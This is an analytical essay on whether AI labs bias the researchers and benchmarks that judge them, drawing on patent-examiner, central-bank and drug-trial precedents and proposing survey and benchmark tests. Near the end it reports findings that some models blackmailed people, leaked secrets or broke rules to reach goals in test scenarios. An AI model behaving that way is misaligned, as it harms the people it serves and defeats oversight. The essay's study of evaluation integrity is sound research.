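A researcher who hopes to work for a lab may treat it favorably before it has offered her anything. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found a similar pattern among American patent examiners, many of whom leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree can start at a firm on as much as $160,000.

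Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to their future employers than to other firms. In the strictest comparison, which adjusted for how generous each examiner was in general and how successful each firm was with other examiners, the difference was 8.5 percentage points. The overall grant rate was 63%. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within specialist units, so examiners couldn't pick easy cases from firms they liked.

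The result could still have arisen without favour, because an examiner who happened to receive excellent applications from one firm would grant them and might then want to work there. To test for this, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms where an examiner might have hoped to work but never did. Examiners' grant rates were 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postcode as their future employer. They were also higher for firms near the examiners' old college, whose location helped to predict where they would later take a job. Examiners had chosen the college before they saw any applications, so the quality of the applications could not have influenced that choice. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such preference.

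The timing is also consistent with favouritism. The gap was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners and smaller during recessions, even though a recession doesn't change an application's merit. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations than other patents, which suggests that the examiners approved weaker inventions.

Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same data as a secret deal. Not every profession behaves this way. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite studies of bank examiners that tended to find no capture. They also cite a study in which law firms that defend companies against the US financial regulator preferred to hire its tougher prosecutors. A lab might likewise hire the outsider who is best at finding faults in its models, because that is a safety researcher's job.

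The same method could work for outside researchers who test models from several labs or grade several labs' safety policies. It could check whether those who later joined Anthropic had judged it more favourably, relative to its rivals, than other researchers did at the time. If hopes of a job influenced their judgements, they should also have been more lenient towards other labs with openings in their speciality, and less lenient when the labs had stopped hiring. Location would be a poor guide to where they hoped to work, since several labs are close together in San Francisco. A harder problem is that researchers choose which models to examine, whereas the patent office assigns applications to examiners. There are also far fewer AI evaluators than patent examiners, so only a large effect would be detectable.

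### A test for biased admission

Suppose 400 applicants to a fellowship trust labs and 400 equally skilled applicants do not. The fellowship admits 48 of the first group (12%) and 24 of the second (6%), so the ratio of admission rates is 2. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 1.25 to 3.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Two thirds of the fellows would trust labs, compared with half of the applicants. If employers then hired from among the fellows with the same two-to-one preference, 80% of their hires would trust labs.

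This example depends mostly on the assumption that the applicants are equally skilled. In the next table, the fellowship admits 15% of strong applicants and 3% of weak ones, regardless of their opinions of labs.

| | Trust labs | Do not trust labs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants | 300, of whom 45 get in | 100, of whom 15 get in |
| Weak applicants | 100, of whom 3 get in | 300, of whom 9 get in |
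| All applicants | 400, of whom 48 get in (12%) | 400, of whom 24 get in (6%) |

The overall ratio is again 2, but only because a larger share of the people who trust labs are strong applicants. Among applicants of the same strength, the ratio is 1. This could easily happen, for instance if people who had worked at technology companies had both better engineering skills and more trust in labs.

Matched applications would deal with this problem. With applicants' permission, a researcher could write two versions of each real application that differ in one passage. In one version, the applicant expects techniques developed inside labs to keep AI safe. In the other, she thinks only outside control can. Reviewers would receive one version at random, so any consistent difference in their scores would come from the passage. Programmes that use language models to grade applications could test thousands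 of pairs in an afternoon without using mentors' time. Where mentors do the scoring, they would have to agree in advance to score some altered applications without knowing which ones. The experiment would measure the effect of expressing distrust of labs, which some applicants may take care not to do.

Blind review would test the same thing with actual applicants. Staff would remove the names of past employers and any statements about labs from a random half of the applications. If the ratio was 2 with the full applications and 1.2 with the edited ones, reviewers' reactions to the missing details would explain most of the gap. If it stayed at 2, the cause would have to be something reviewers could still see, such as skills or the choice of research topic.

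Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off for admission can test whether admission itself sends people to labs. The two groups should be almost equally good, so if many more of one group later work at labs, the fellowship is probably the cause. At MATS, the cut-off for the final stage, which about 600 applicants reach, would not work for this comparison. People who only just reached that stage almost never got onto a shortlist, so reaching it hardly changed their chance of a place. The cut-off between the last offer and the first name on the waiting list is more useful, but it yields only a few people per stream, so several fellowships would have to pool their data over several years.

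The same cutoff can reveal a double standard. If reviewers demand more from applicants who distrust labs, those who barely get in will be better researchers, on average, than barely admitted applicants who trust labs. Outside experts could test this by comparing the two groups' later work without knowing who wrote it. Mentors' ratings would be a poor substitute because they include mission alignment and come from the people who chose the fellows.

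## Whether risk estimates change after joining a lab

Fellowships and labs may favour applicants who already trust labs, but a job could also change what a researcher thinks. One way to look for such a change is to track researchers' risk estimates. A risk estimate is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a specific bad outcome by a specific date, such as a 20% chance that AI kills most people by 2050.

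Surveys usually compare lab staff with outsiders. If lab staff put the risk at 20% and outsiders put it at 26%, working at a lab may have made the staff less worried, or less worried people may have been more willing to take the jobs. A single survey can't show which explanation is right. Even if the two groups give the same estimate, working at a lab may still have lowered the staff's estimates, because unusually worried people may join a lab to make it safer and then gradually come to share their colleagues' confidence.

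### The same people, before and after

To detect conversion, researchers have to ask the same people the same question before and after they join a lab. They also have to ask similar people who did not join, at the same two times. This comparison group shows how far opinion would probably have moved anyway, for instance because of a new model or a widely reported accident. The estimated effect of joining is

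(joiners' later estimate − joiners' earlier estimate) − (comparison group's later estimate − its earlier estimate).

If joiners' risk estimates fall from 30% to 20% and the comparison group's fall from 30% to 26%, the effect is (20 − 30) − (26 − 30) = −6 percentage points. The other 4 points of the joiners' decline probably had nothing to do with the job. The table compares this result with three others.

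| What happened | Joiners | Comparison group | Gap afterwards | Estimated effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion only | 30% → 20% | 30% → 26% | −6 | −6 |
| Selection only | 24% → 20% | 30% → 26% | −6 | 0 |
| Some of each | 27% → 20% | 30% → 26% | −6 | −3 |
| Worried people join, then convert | 36% → 26% | 30% → 26% | 0 | −6 |

A survey taken only after people joined would find 20% and 26% in each of the first three rows. If selection is the only effect, the whole 6-point gap existed before anyone joined. In the last row, lab staff and outsiders agree afterwards even though the job lowered the joiners' estimates.

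The calculation assumes that without the job, joiners would have changed their estimates as much as the comparison group did. An extra survey a year earlier can test this. Suppose the joiners' estimate was 40% in that survey and the comparison group's was 34%. The joiners' estimates would have been falling 6 points a year faster than the others' before they started work, and the job may have had no effect. Some joiners may have begun to think better of labs because they hoped to work at one, as patent examiners seem to have done with law firms, so the first survey should reach people before they apply.

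Good comparison groups are hard to find. People who turn down a lab's offer were qualified enough to get one, but some declined because they distrust the lab. People who join a year later may be a better choice, since they wanted the same job but have not yet started it.

Leaving out people who quit can make joining a lab appear to change risk estimates when it doesn't. Suppose 100 people join with an average estimate of 30%. A year later, the 80 who are still there average 20%, and the 20 who left average 50%. The average for all 100 is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26%, the same as in the comparison group, so joining had no effect on average. If the 80 who stayed had also started at 30%, a study of them alone would report an effect of −6 points.

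Comparing changes in percentage points can mislead when the groups start with very different estimates. If joiners go from 10% to 5% and the comparison group goes from 40% to 20%, both have halved their estimates, yet the formula gives an effect of +15 points. Matching people on their first answer avoids this.

A study would also need about 100 joiners and 100 non-joiners to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect, if the changes in individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points. The 70 or so fellows Anthropic has probably hired would not be enough.

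Each survey should also include a question about how likely a named lab is to control the danger, since respondents' trust in a lab can change while their worry about AI stays the same.

### Surveys that record where people work

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after study of people who joined labs. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports an early survey of safety researchers that recorded their employers. About 117 people received the survey and 44 replied. Respondents estimated how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, first because people had not done enough technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, respectively.

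Respondents could name their employer, and 27 did. Nobody named DeepMind, and Anthropic had only just started. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism, stood out most. Its five respondents had a median of 70% on the second question, against 26% for the others who named an employer. A comparison of lab staff with outsiders would therefore have depended heavily on how many of the outsiders worked there.

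Individual estimates also vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In a group of 20, swapping one for the other would move the average by 5 percentage points, almost as much as the effect in the worked example, whereas medians are steadier in small groups.

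The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. Participants included 57 people recruited from industry, 61 from computer science, 66 from economics and 96 from policy. Each participant stated a main affiliation when joining the panel, so a computer scientist who had moved to a lab counted as industry.

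Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of the four groups on questions about the speed of AI progress, such as how well AI would do on a hard mathematics test by 2030. The groups largely agreed. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The researchers found no support for the popular idea that employees of AI companies expect faster progress than other experts.

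This is some evidence against a large difference in outlook between industry and universities, but only weak evidence about capture. The questions were about progress and adoption, not catastrophe or trust in labs, and the industry group included people at well-funded AI companies that are not frontier labs. With about 60 people in each group, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. If risk estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, differences smaller than about 13 points would often be missed.

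The panel has the advantage of surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results for the first repeated question, which asked how much AI will affect society by 2040. On the scale used, 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute compared answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

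Individual forecasts changed more than the average did, in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than that. If a few panel members changed their minds after joining a lab, that would not prove that the move changed their minds, because many people who did not move changed theirs too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated surveys like this one may help distinguish genuine updating from noise.

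The panel could provide a baseline for a study of conversion. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a later round in which panel members estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. If the institute repeated the question and recorded every change of employer, it could compare members who joined labs with those who did not. But few would join. If 5% of the 223 participants from computer science, economics and policy moved to a lab in a year, that would be 11 people. With the same spread as before, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way, too wide to detect a 6-point effect.

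Other surveys are less suitable. In the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, more than 4,000 researchers in industry, universities and government answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" Their answers suggest that existential risk is not the main concern of most AI researchers. But answers to an open question don't give probabilities to compare, and a researcher's greatest worry can stay the same even if their estimate of its probability halves.

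To compare researchers' risk estimates before and after they join a lab, the survey wording has to stay exactly the same. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people losing control of AI. A disaster cannot be more likely to happen from one cause than from any cause, so the difference must come from the wording or from who answered each question.

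Asking the same people a question twice can take little effort. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports identical surveys before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It matched the answers of 89 people, whose median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70% afterwards. The surveys were only hours apart, so little besides the event was likely to change people's minds. Many other things could change them over a year at a lab, so a comparison group would matter more there.

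### Central bankers who judged their own policy

The worry about lab staff has a close precedent in economics. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge quantities of bonds to stimulate their economies, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). The central banks' own researchers wrote many of the studies of whether it worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of its effects in the United States, Britain and the euro area.

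Among studies that tested for statistical significance, every one with a central bank author found that asset purchases had a significant effect on economic output, compared with only half of those written entirely by academics. The average study estimated that the purchases raised output by 1.57% at their peak. Papers written entirely by central bankers reported a peak effect 0.72 percentage points larger than papers written entirely by academics, after adjusting for the country, the number of authors and their experience. The gap was similar among papers published in journals, so poor quality is an unlikely explanation.

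Martin Weale, who had helped to set Britain's interest rates, and Tomasz Wieladek objected in 2022 that some of these results stopped being statistically significant when they gave less weight to extreme estimates. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues replied, in a paper also called *Fifty Shades of QE*, that most of the extreme estimates came from influential central bank papers in respectable journals, and saw no reason to discount them.

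Fabo and colleagues also put central bankers' job titles on a six-point scale and recorded the first change in each person's position after a paper came out. Reporting an effect on output one standard deviation larger was associated with a gain of 0.59 of a rank, a little more than half the step from Economist to Senior Economist. The association was stronger for senior researchers.

This part of the study covers only 27 people, some of whom wrote more than one paper. The link also disappeared when the sample included authors with no recorded change of job, which Fabo and colleagues attribute partly to out-of-date CVs. They say the link does not prove that the findings caused the promotions. Someone devoted to the bank might both favour its policy and work harder.

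Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, is an exception because its leaders opposed the bond buying. Its researchers found smaller effects on output than academics did, while researchers at other central banks found larger ones. We would expect this pattern if researchers follow their managers, and it is hard to explain by central bankers' better understanding of the policy. But only two Bundesbank papers estimated the effect on output, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

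Fabo and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness as comparing lab staff with outsiders. They did not follow economists who moved from a university to a central bank, so they cannot tell whether the job changes economists' views or attracts people who already hold them. They acknowledge that people who believe in government intervention may choose to work at central banks, while sceptics stay in universities.

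The Bundesbank comparison is worth copying in AI safety, because labs' leaders also disagree about how dangerous AI is. If new staff adopt their leaders' views, people who join a lab that stresses danger should become more worried, and people who join a more relaxed one should become less worried. If estimates rose by 5 points among the first lab's recruits and fell by 5 points among an equal number at the other, a study that pooled them would find no effect, even though both labs had changed their recruits' minds. Studies should therefore report results for each lab separately.

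### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for almost seven years before joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Shortly before starting, he published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), which lists the possibility that a company will "distort your views directly" among the arguments against joining. He thought Anthropic might be something of an echo chamber and that people absorb the opinions around them. He also worried about coming to depend on a high salary and about holding shares that would make him reluctant to harm the company's business.

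As precautions, he planned to keep talking to people with different views about AI and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see his shares lose value. But he would not promise that his opinions would never move closer to his colleagues', because he might learn something that justified the change.

Carlsmith's essay is a rare dated record of what a researcher thought before joining a lab. He thought there was a double-digit percent chance that AI would destroy humanity's future, and believed he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic. He also thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance. If he still thinks Anthropic is good for the world in a few years, selection would explain it, since he held that view before he joined.

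The essay is an imprecise baseline, though. "Double-digit" covers 10% to 99%, so his estimate could fall from 60% to 15% without contradicting what he wrote. His former employer also has ties to Anthropic, so he was not a complete outsider before he moved.

### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

After three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, according to Huamani (2026). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

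Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that an employee left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized OpenAI too. Without a record of his views from before he worked at either lab, we cannot tell whether the work made him more worried.

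Two Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, a long career at a lab does not usually make people complacent. But the pattern could come from selection, since worried people founded Anthropic and its earliest staff have had the most time to rise. Both men still worked there, so their worry had not stopped them from contributing to the company's work.

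### Where lab staff send their money

Political donations are another sign of what employees think. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) examines donations in a June congressional primary in New York. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed Alex Bores, a candidate who supported states' right to pass AI safety laws. The OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Anthropic's employees gave in line with their executives.

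The donations show that these employees had not adopted their president's politics while working for OpenAI. Most people never give large sums to candidates, so the donations do not show what a typical employee thinks. The agreement at Anthropic is harder to interpret, because its staff may have supported such laws before they were hired, come to support them at work, or wanted to please their bosses.

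Donation records could support a before-and-after study without a survey. US federal records list the date of each larger donation and the donor's employer, so researchers could see whether the same people backed different candidates after they joined a lab. Researchers would need to compare these donors with technology workers who donated over the same period but did not change jobs, because the candidates and issues change at every election. The records are also public, and an employee who expects her boss to read them may donate less freely.

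### Private belief and public statement

A researcher who stops giving high risk estimates after joining a lab may have changed her mind, or she may have changed only what she says. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated terms about what he could publish. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He informally updates the company's communications staff on what he plans to write about AI. Even with these terms, he expected social pressure to have some effect.

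Researchers could separate belief from speech by asking people for the same risk estimate twice, once for publication under their name and once anonymously. If the public estimates of people who join labs fall by 10 points relative to the comparison group and their anonymous estimates don't change, the job has affected only what they are willing to say publicly. If both fall by 10 points, the job has probably affected what they believe.

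Some staff might not trust a promise of anonymity. Researchers can get around this with a list experiment. They show a random half of the staff three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "My employer should stop training more capable models for now." If the two halves agree with 1.5 and 1.9 statements on average, about 40% of the staff agree with the sensitive one, though nobody can tell which individuals do. If only 15% say so under their own names, many are keeping quiet. But with 200 people in each half, the margin of error could easily be 15 to 20 percentage points.

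Paying for accuracy also encourages honesty. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel pays participants partly according to how accurate their forecasts are, so an employee who gave her company's view without believing it could expect to lose money. This works for events in the next year or two but not for human extinction, because forecasters could not be paid afterward.

### New information or motivated reasoning

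If people's private estimates do fall after they join a lab, these people may have learned something reassuring, since lab staff can see unreleased models, test results and safeguards that outsiders cannot. They may also be engaging in motivated reasoning, accepting an argument more readily because they want its conclusion to be true. Either could produce the 6-point effect in the worked example, but the effect would count as capture only if motivated reasoning were involved. The table shows observations that could help distinguish the two explanations.

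| Observation | If joiners learned something | If they reasoned towards a convenient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of events in the next year | Become more accurate | Err more often in the lab's favour |
| Answers to different questions | Some become more favourable to the lab and others less | Nearly all become more favourable |
| Outsiders who see the same evidence | Change their estimates in the same way | Change them less or not at all |
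| Colleagues with equal access but fewer shares | Give similar estimates | Are less favourable to the lab |

Short-term forecasts are the most practical test because they can soon be checked against what happens. Suppose people estimated the chance that outside testers would break a new model's safeguards within a month at 40% before joining a lab and 30% afterward. Their forecasts have become more accurate if testers succeed 30% of the time, but less accurate, in a direction that suits their employer, if the rate is 45%. The questions have to cover models from several labs so that researchers can check whether staff are too optimistic about all models or only about their own company's.

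Outsiders' forecasts are an unreliable standard of accuracy. Murphy and colleagues note that in an earlier forecasting tournament, both experts and superforecasters significantly underestimated how far AI would progress by 2025. A lab employee's estimates may therefore become more accurate as they move away from the outside consensus.

Showing outsiders the lab's evidence would be a more direct test, but it would need the lab's cooperation. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. A similar exercise could pair recent recruits with outsiders who had given the same estimates a year earlier. The outsiders would sign confidentiality agreements, read the reports the recruits had found reassuring, and give new estimates before discussing them. If their estimates fell as far as the recruits'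 had, the information would be enough to explain the change. The lab should not choose the reports, since it could leave out the alarming ones.

Researchers could compare the risk estimates of people who already have inside information but own different amounts of the company. A contractor or outside evaluator may see much of what an employee sees without owning any shares. Employees who joined before the share price rose also have far more at stake than recent recruits in similar jobs, but they have learned more and had longer to absorb the lab's culture, which would confound the comparison. Tracking the same employees' estimates as they sell or give away their shares would partly avoid this problem, and many of Anthropic's staff will be free to sell or give away theirs from spring 2027.

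## Who chooses the benchmarks

A company can make its product look good without reporting false results, because it often chooses what to test and what to compare it with. Drug companies, for example, often test their drugs against a placebo or another of their own drugs rather than a rival's.

*Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (2010) covers 577 trials registered in 2006 that involved the 15 companies with the most registered trials. In 67% of them, all the treatments compared belonged to one company. Two or more companies sponsored a direct comparison of their different treatments in only 18 trials.

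Researchers without industry money often avoid direct comparisons between treatments too. In *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations*, Dunn, Mandl and colleagues (2013) examined 228 drug trials in children with conditions such as epilepsy and attention deficit disorder. Only 8% of the industry-funded trials compared one drug with another, against 17% of the rest. Industry money may explain that difference, but it can't explain why five out of six independent trials made no such comparison.

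When companies test their drugs against a rival's, they can choose conditions that favour their own. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* looked at company-funded trials of newer antipsychotics. Two doctors read 30 abstracts with the drug names and doses hidden, and judged that 27 favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid for them.

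The doses may be one reason. Risperidone's manufacturer tested it at 2 to 6 mg a day, while some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg, a dose high enough to make the drug less effective and harder to tolerate. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, although 20 mg worked best. The reviewers say they can't prove these choices changed the results. Companies can also make success easier by aiming to show only that their drug is not much worse than a rival. According to *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, 55 of 57 industry-funded trials of this or a similar kind succeeded.

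AI labs make a comparable choice when they pick benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. A lab could favour safety tests that mostly measure general ability, report only the tests its model does well on, or pay for a test and own it. Researchers can look for each of these practices even if every reported result is accurate.

### Safety tests that measure general ability

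If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a lab can announce progress on safety just by building a bigger model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used their title word for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety. They checked how easily existing tests allowed it, in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine.
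2. They rescaled each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more because its scores were more spread out.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most between models. This sum was each model's capability score, and it captured 70.8% of the variation in the results.
4. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

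The table gives some of their results. A higher score always means a safer model.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
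| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety tests they studied correlated closely with general ability. The weapons test correlates with ability almost as strongly as QuALITY does, but negatively, so a lab can't improve a model's score on it merely by making the model more capable.

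The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of test. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Suppose one model is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Among the chat models, calibration measured by the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

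Ren and colleagues also accuse Google DeepMind of misusing a test of bias called BBQ. One half contains questions whose answers are unclear, to see whether a model falls back on stereotypes. The other half gives the model enough information to answer, and checks its comprehension. Google DeepMind reported higher scores on the comprehension half as a safety result, although those scores had a 76.8% correlation with general ability.

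### What the correlations can prove

Readers raised two good objections to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary of their work. The first was that the more capable models were also newer and had probably received more safety training, which could produce the correlation by itself. The second was that a test can correlate highly with ability and still give companies nothing to advertise. If every model scores between 70% and 72%, the ranking may follow ability perfectly, but the differences are too small to promote. One of the researchers largely accepted both points and said that the correlations might not hold for later models.

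Some correlation with ability is also legitimate. A model that misunderstands a question about mixing medicines can hurt someone, so a model that understands it is safer in that respect. The score becomes misleading when a lab credits this improvement to its safety work. To avoid this, the lab could report how much a model's score differs from the score its general ability predicts. If a new model scores 82 and its predecessor scored 70, but models of its ability typically score 80, only 2 of the 12 points gained might reflect something other than greater ability.

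Newer evidence is more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models with more general knowledge were better at this overall (a correlation of 0.71) but hardly better at recognising harmless records (0.16). The second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models tested.

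More capable models tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail people or leak secrets, but the correlation between general ability and good behaviour was −0.44 among 21 models and only −0.16 among 40. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compared ability with resistance to attacks in ten models, too few to show whether the relationship was positive or negative. A correlation from a handful of models is therefore poor evidence for or against safetywashing.

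A test can also reward incompetence. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that took three of the tests. It was also the worst at recognising harmless records, getting only 4% right. R-Judge's main score has a different flaw, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

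These studies show that labs could mislead people with safety tests. To show capture, a study would have to find that labs, and researchers with ties to them, choose tests that mainly measure general ability more often than independent researchers do. Ren and colleagues did not compare the two groups' choices. They blame some safetywashing on public relations, and some on researchers who describe ordinary work as safety research to please grantmakers.

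### Reporting the best results

Suppose a model takes ten equally valid safety tests, and its scores follow a bell curve with a true average of 80 and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best three scores will typically be 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66 standard deviations above the true average. If a lab reports only those three, their average will be about 80 + 5 × 1.07 = 85.3, which overstates the model's safety by about 5 points.

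| Tests reported | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|
| Best 1 of 10 | 7.7 points |
| Best 3 of 10 | 5.3 points |
| Best 5 of 10 | 3.7 points |
| Best 8 of 10 | 1.6 points |
| All 10 | 0 |

Suppose the lab releases a successor that is exactly as safe but happens to do well on different tests. If the lab keeps the three tests it reported last time, the successor will probably score about 80 and seem less safe. If the lab picks the best three again, it can report 85 again. A lab that reports selectively therefore has a reason to keep changing its tests.

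Different tests of the same models can give opposite results. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), researchers attacked two generations of models with harmful requests, some in text alone and some with images. Between the two generations of GPT models, the success rate of text attacks fell by 4%, while the rate for attacks with images rose by 18%. A company that reported only the text results could truthfully announce an improvement.

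### Which tests labs report

Nearly all leading developers report their models' results on tests of general ability, but few report results on standard safety and fairness tests, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. Most entries in the report's table of safety and fairness tests are empty. AI News reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of these tests, and that only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks.

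Despite the empty table, labs do publish safety results, including results from tests they design themselves. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine AI providers publish numerical safety results and six compare new versions with old ones. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 is more than 200 pages long. But buyers can't easily compare models from different companies if each company uses different tests. A company that compares a model only with its predecessors is like a drug company that tests a new drug only against its own older drugs.

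The largest audit, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers social harms such as bias, pollution and loss of privacy. It graded 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. A report scored 0 on a subject if it did not mention it and 3 if it explained the test in enough detail for readers to interpret the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64.

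This gap exaggerates how much more careful the outsiders are. Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for these subjects, so nearly every study covered the subject it was graded on, while a developer scored 0 for each subject it left out. Developers without products to sell are a better comparison. At release, companies and nonprofits both averaged 0.56, universities 0.77 and government bodies 0.36. If commercial interests were the main reason for thin reporting, nonprofits should have scored higher than companies.

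Changes over time are harder to excuse. Meta described its tests for bias in detail when it released its early Llama models, but described them only vaguely for its most recent release. Google's and Anthropic's reports also became less detailed. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply across the industry after 2023, although developers had already shown they could report them. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that build models. One said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies leave out environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad".

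Those remarks are direct evidence of a motive, though they come from a few anonymous people and concern subjects peripheral to AI safety. The audit left out areas that labs may give more attention, such as biological weapons. It also graded whether developers reported tests, so it can't show whether they dropped tests on which their models had got worse.

### Outside tests of successive models

Outsiders who give the same test to old and new models avoid this problem. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios to see if they would break rules to reach a goal. The misconduct rate fell in five of the newer models and rose in four. The increases for Grok (22.8 percentage points) and GPT (14.9 points) were too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

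Researchers could count how often labs' own reports show a new model doing worse than its predecessor. If outside tests found declines in four of nine cases and labs reported them in only one of 20, selective reporting would be a plausible explanation. But the labs might instead have tested the problems they had worked hardest to fix. To distinguish the two, outsiders could run each lab's discarded tests on its new model. If the model did as well on those as on the tests the lab kept, the lab would have a good defence against the charge of selective reporting.

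*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) ran a similar check on tests of general ability. It compared models' results on nine tests that developers had probably optimised for with their results on ten others, and found no statistically significant sign that developers had tuned their models to particular tests or reported scores strategically. This is some evidence against widespread manipulation, but labs may behave differently with safety tests, which fewer outsiders repeat.

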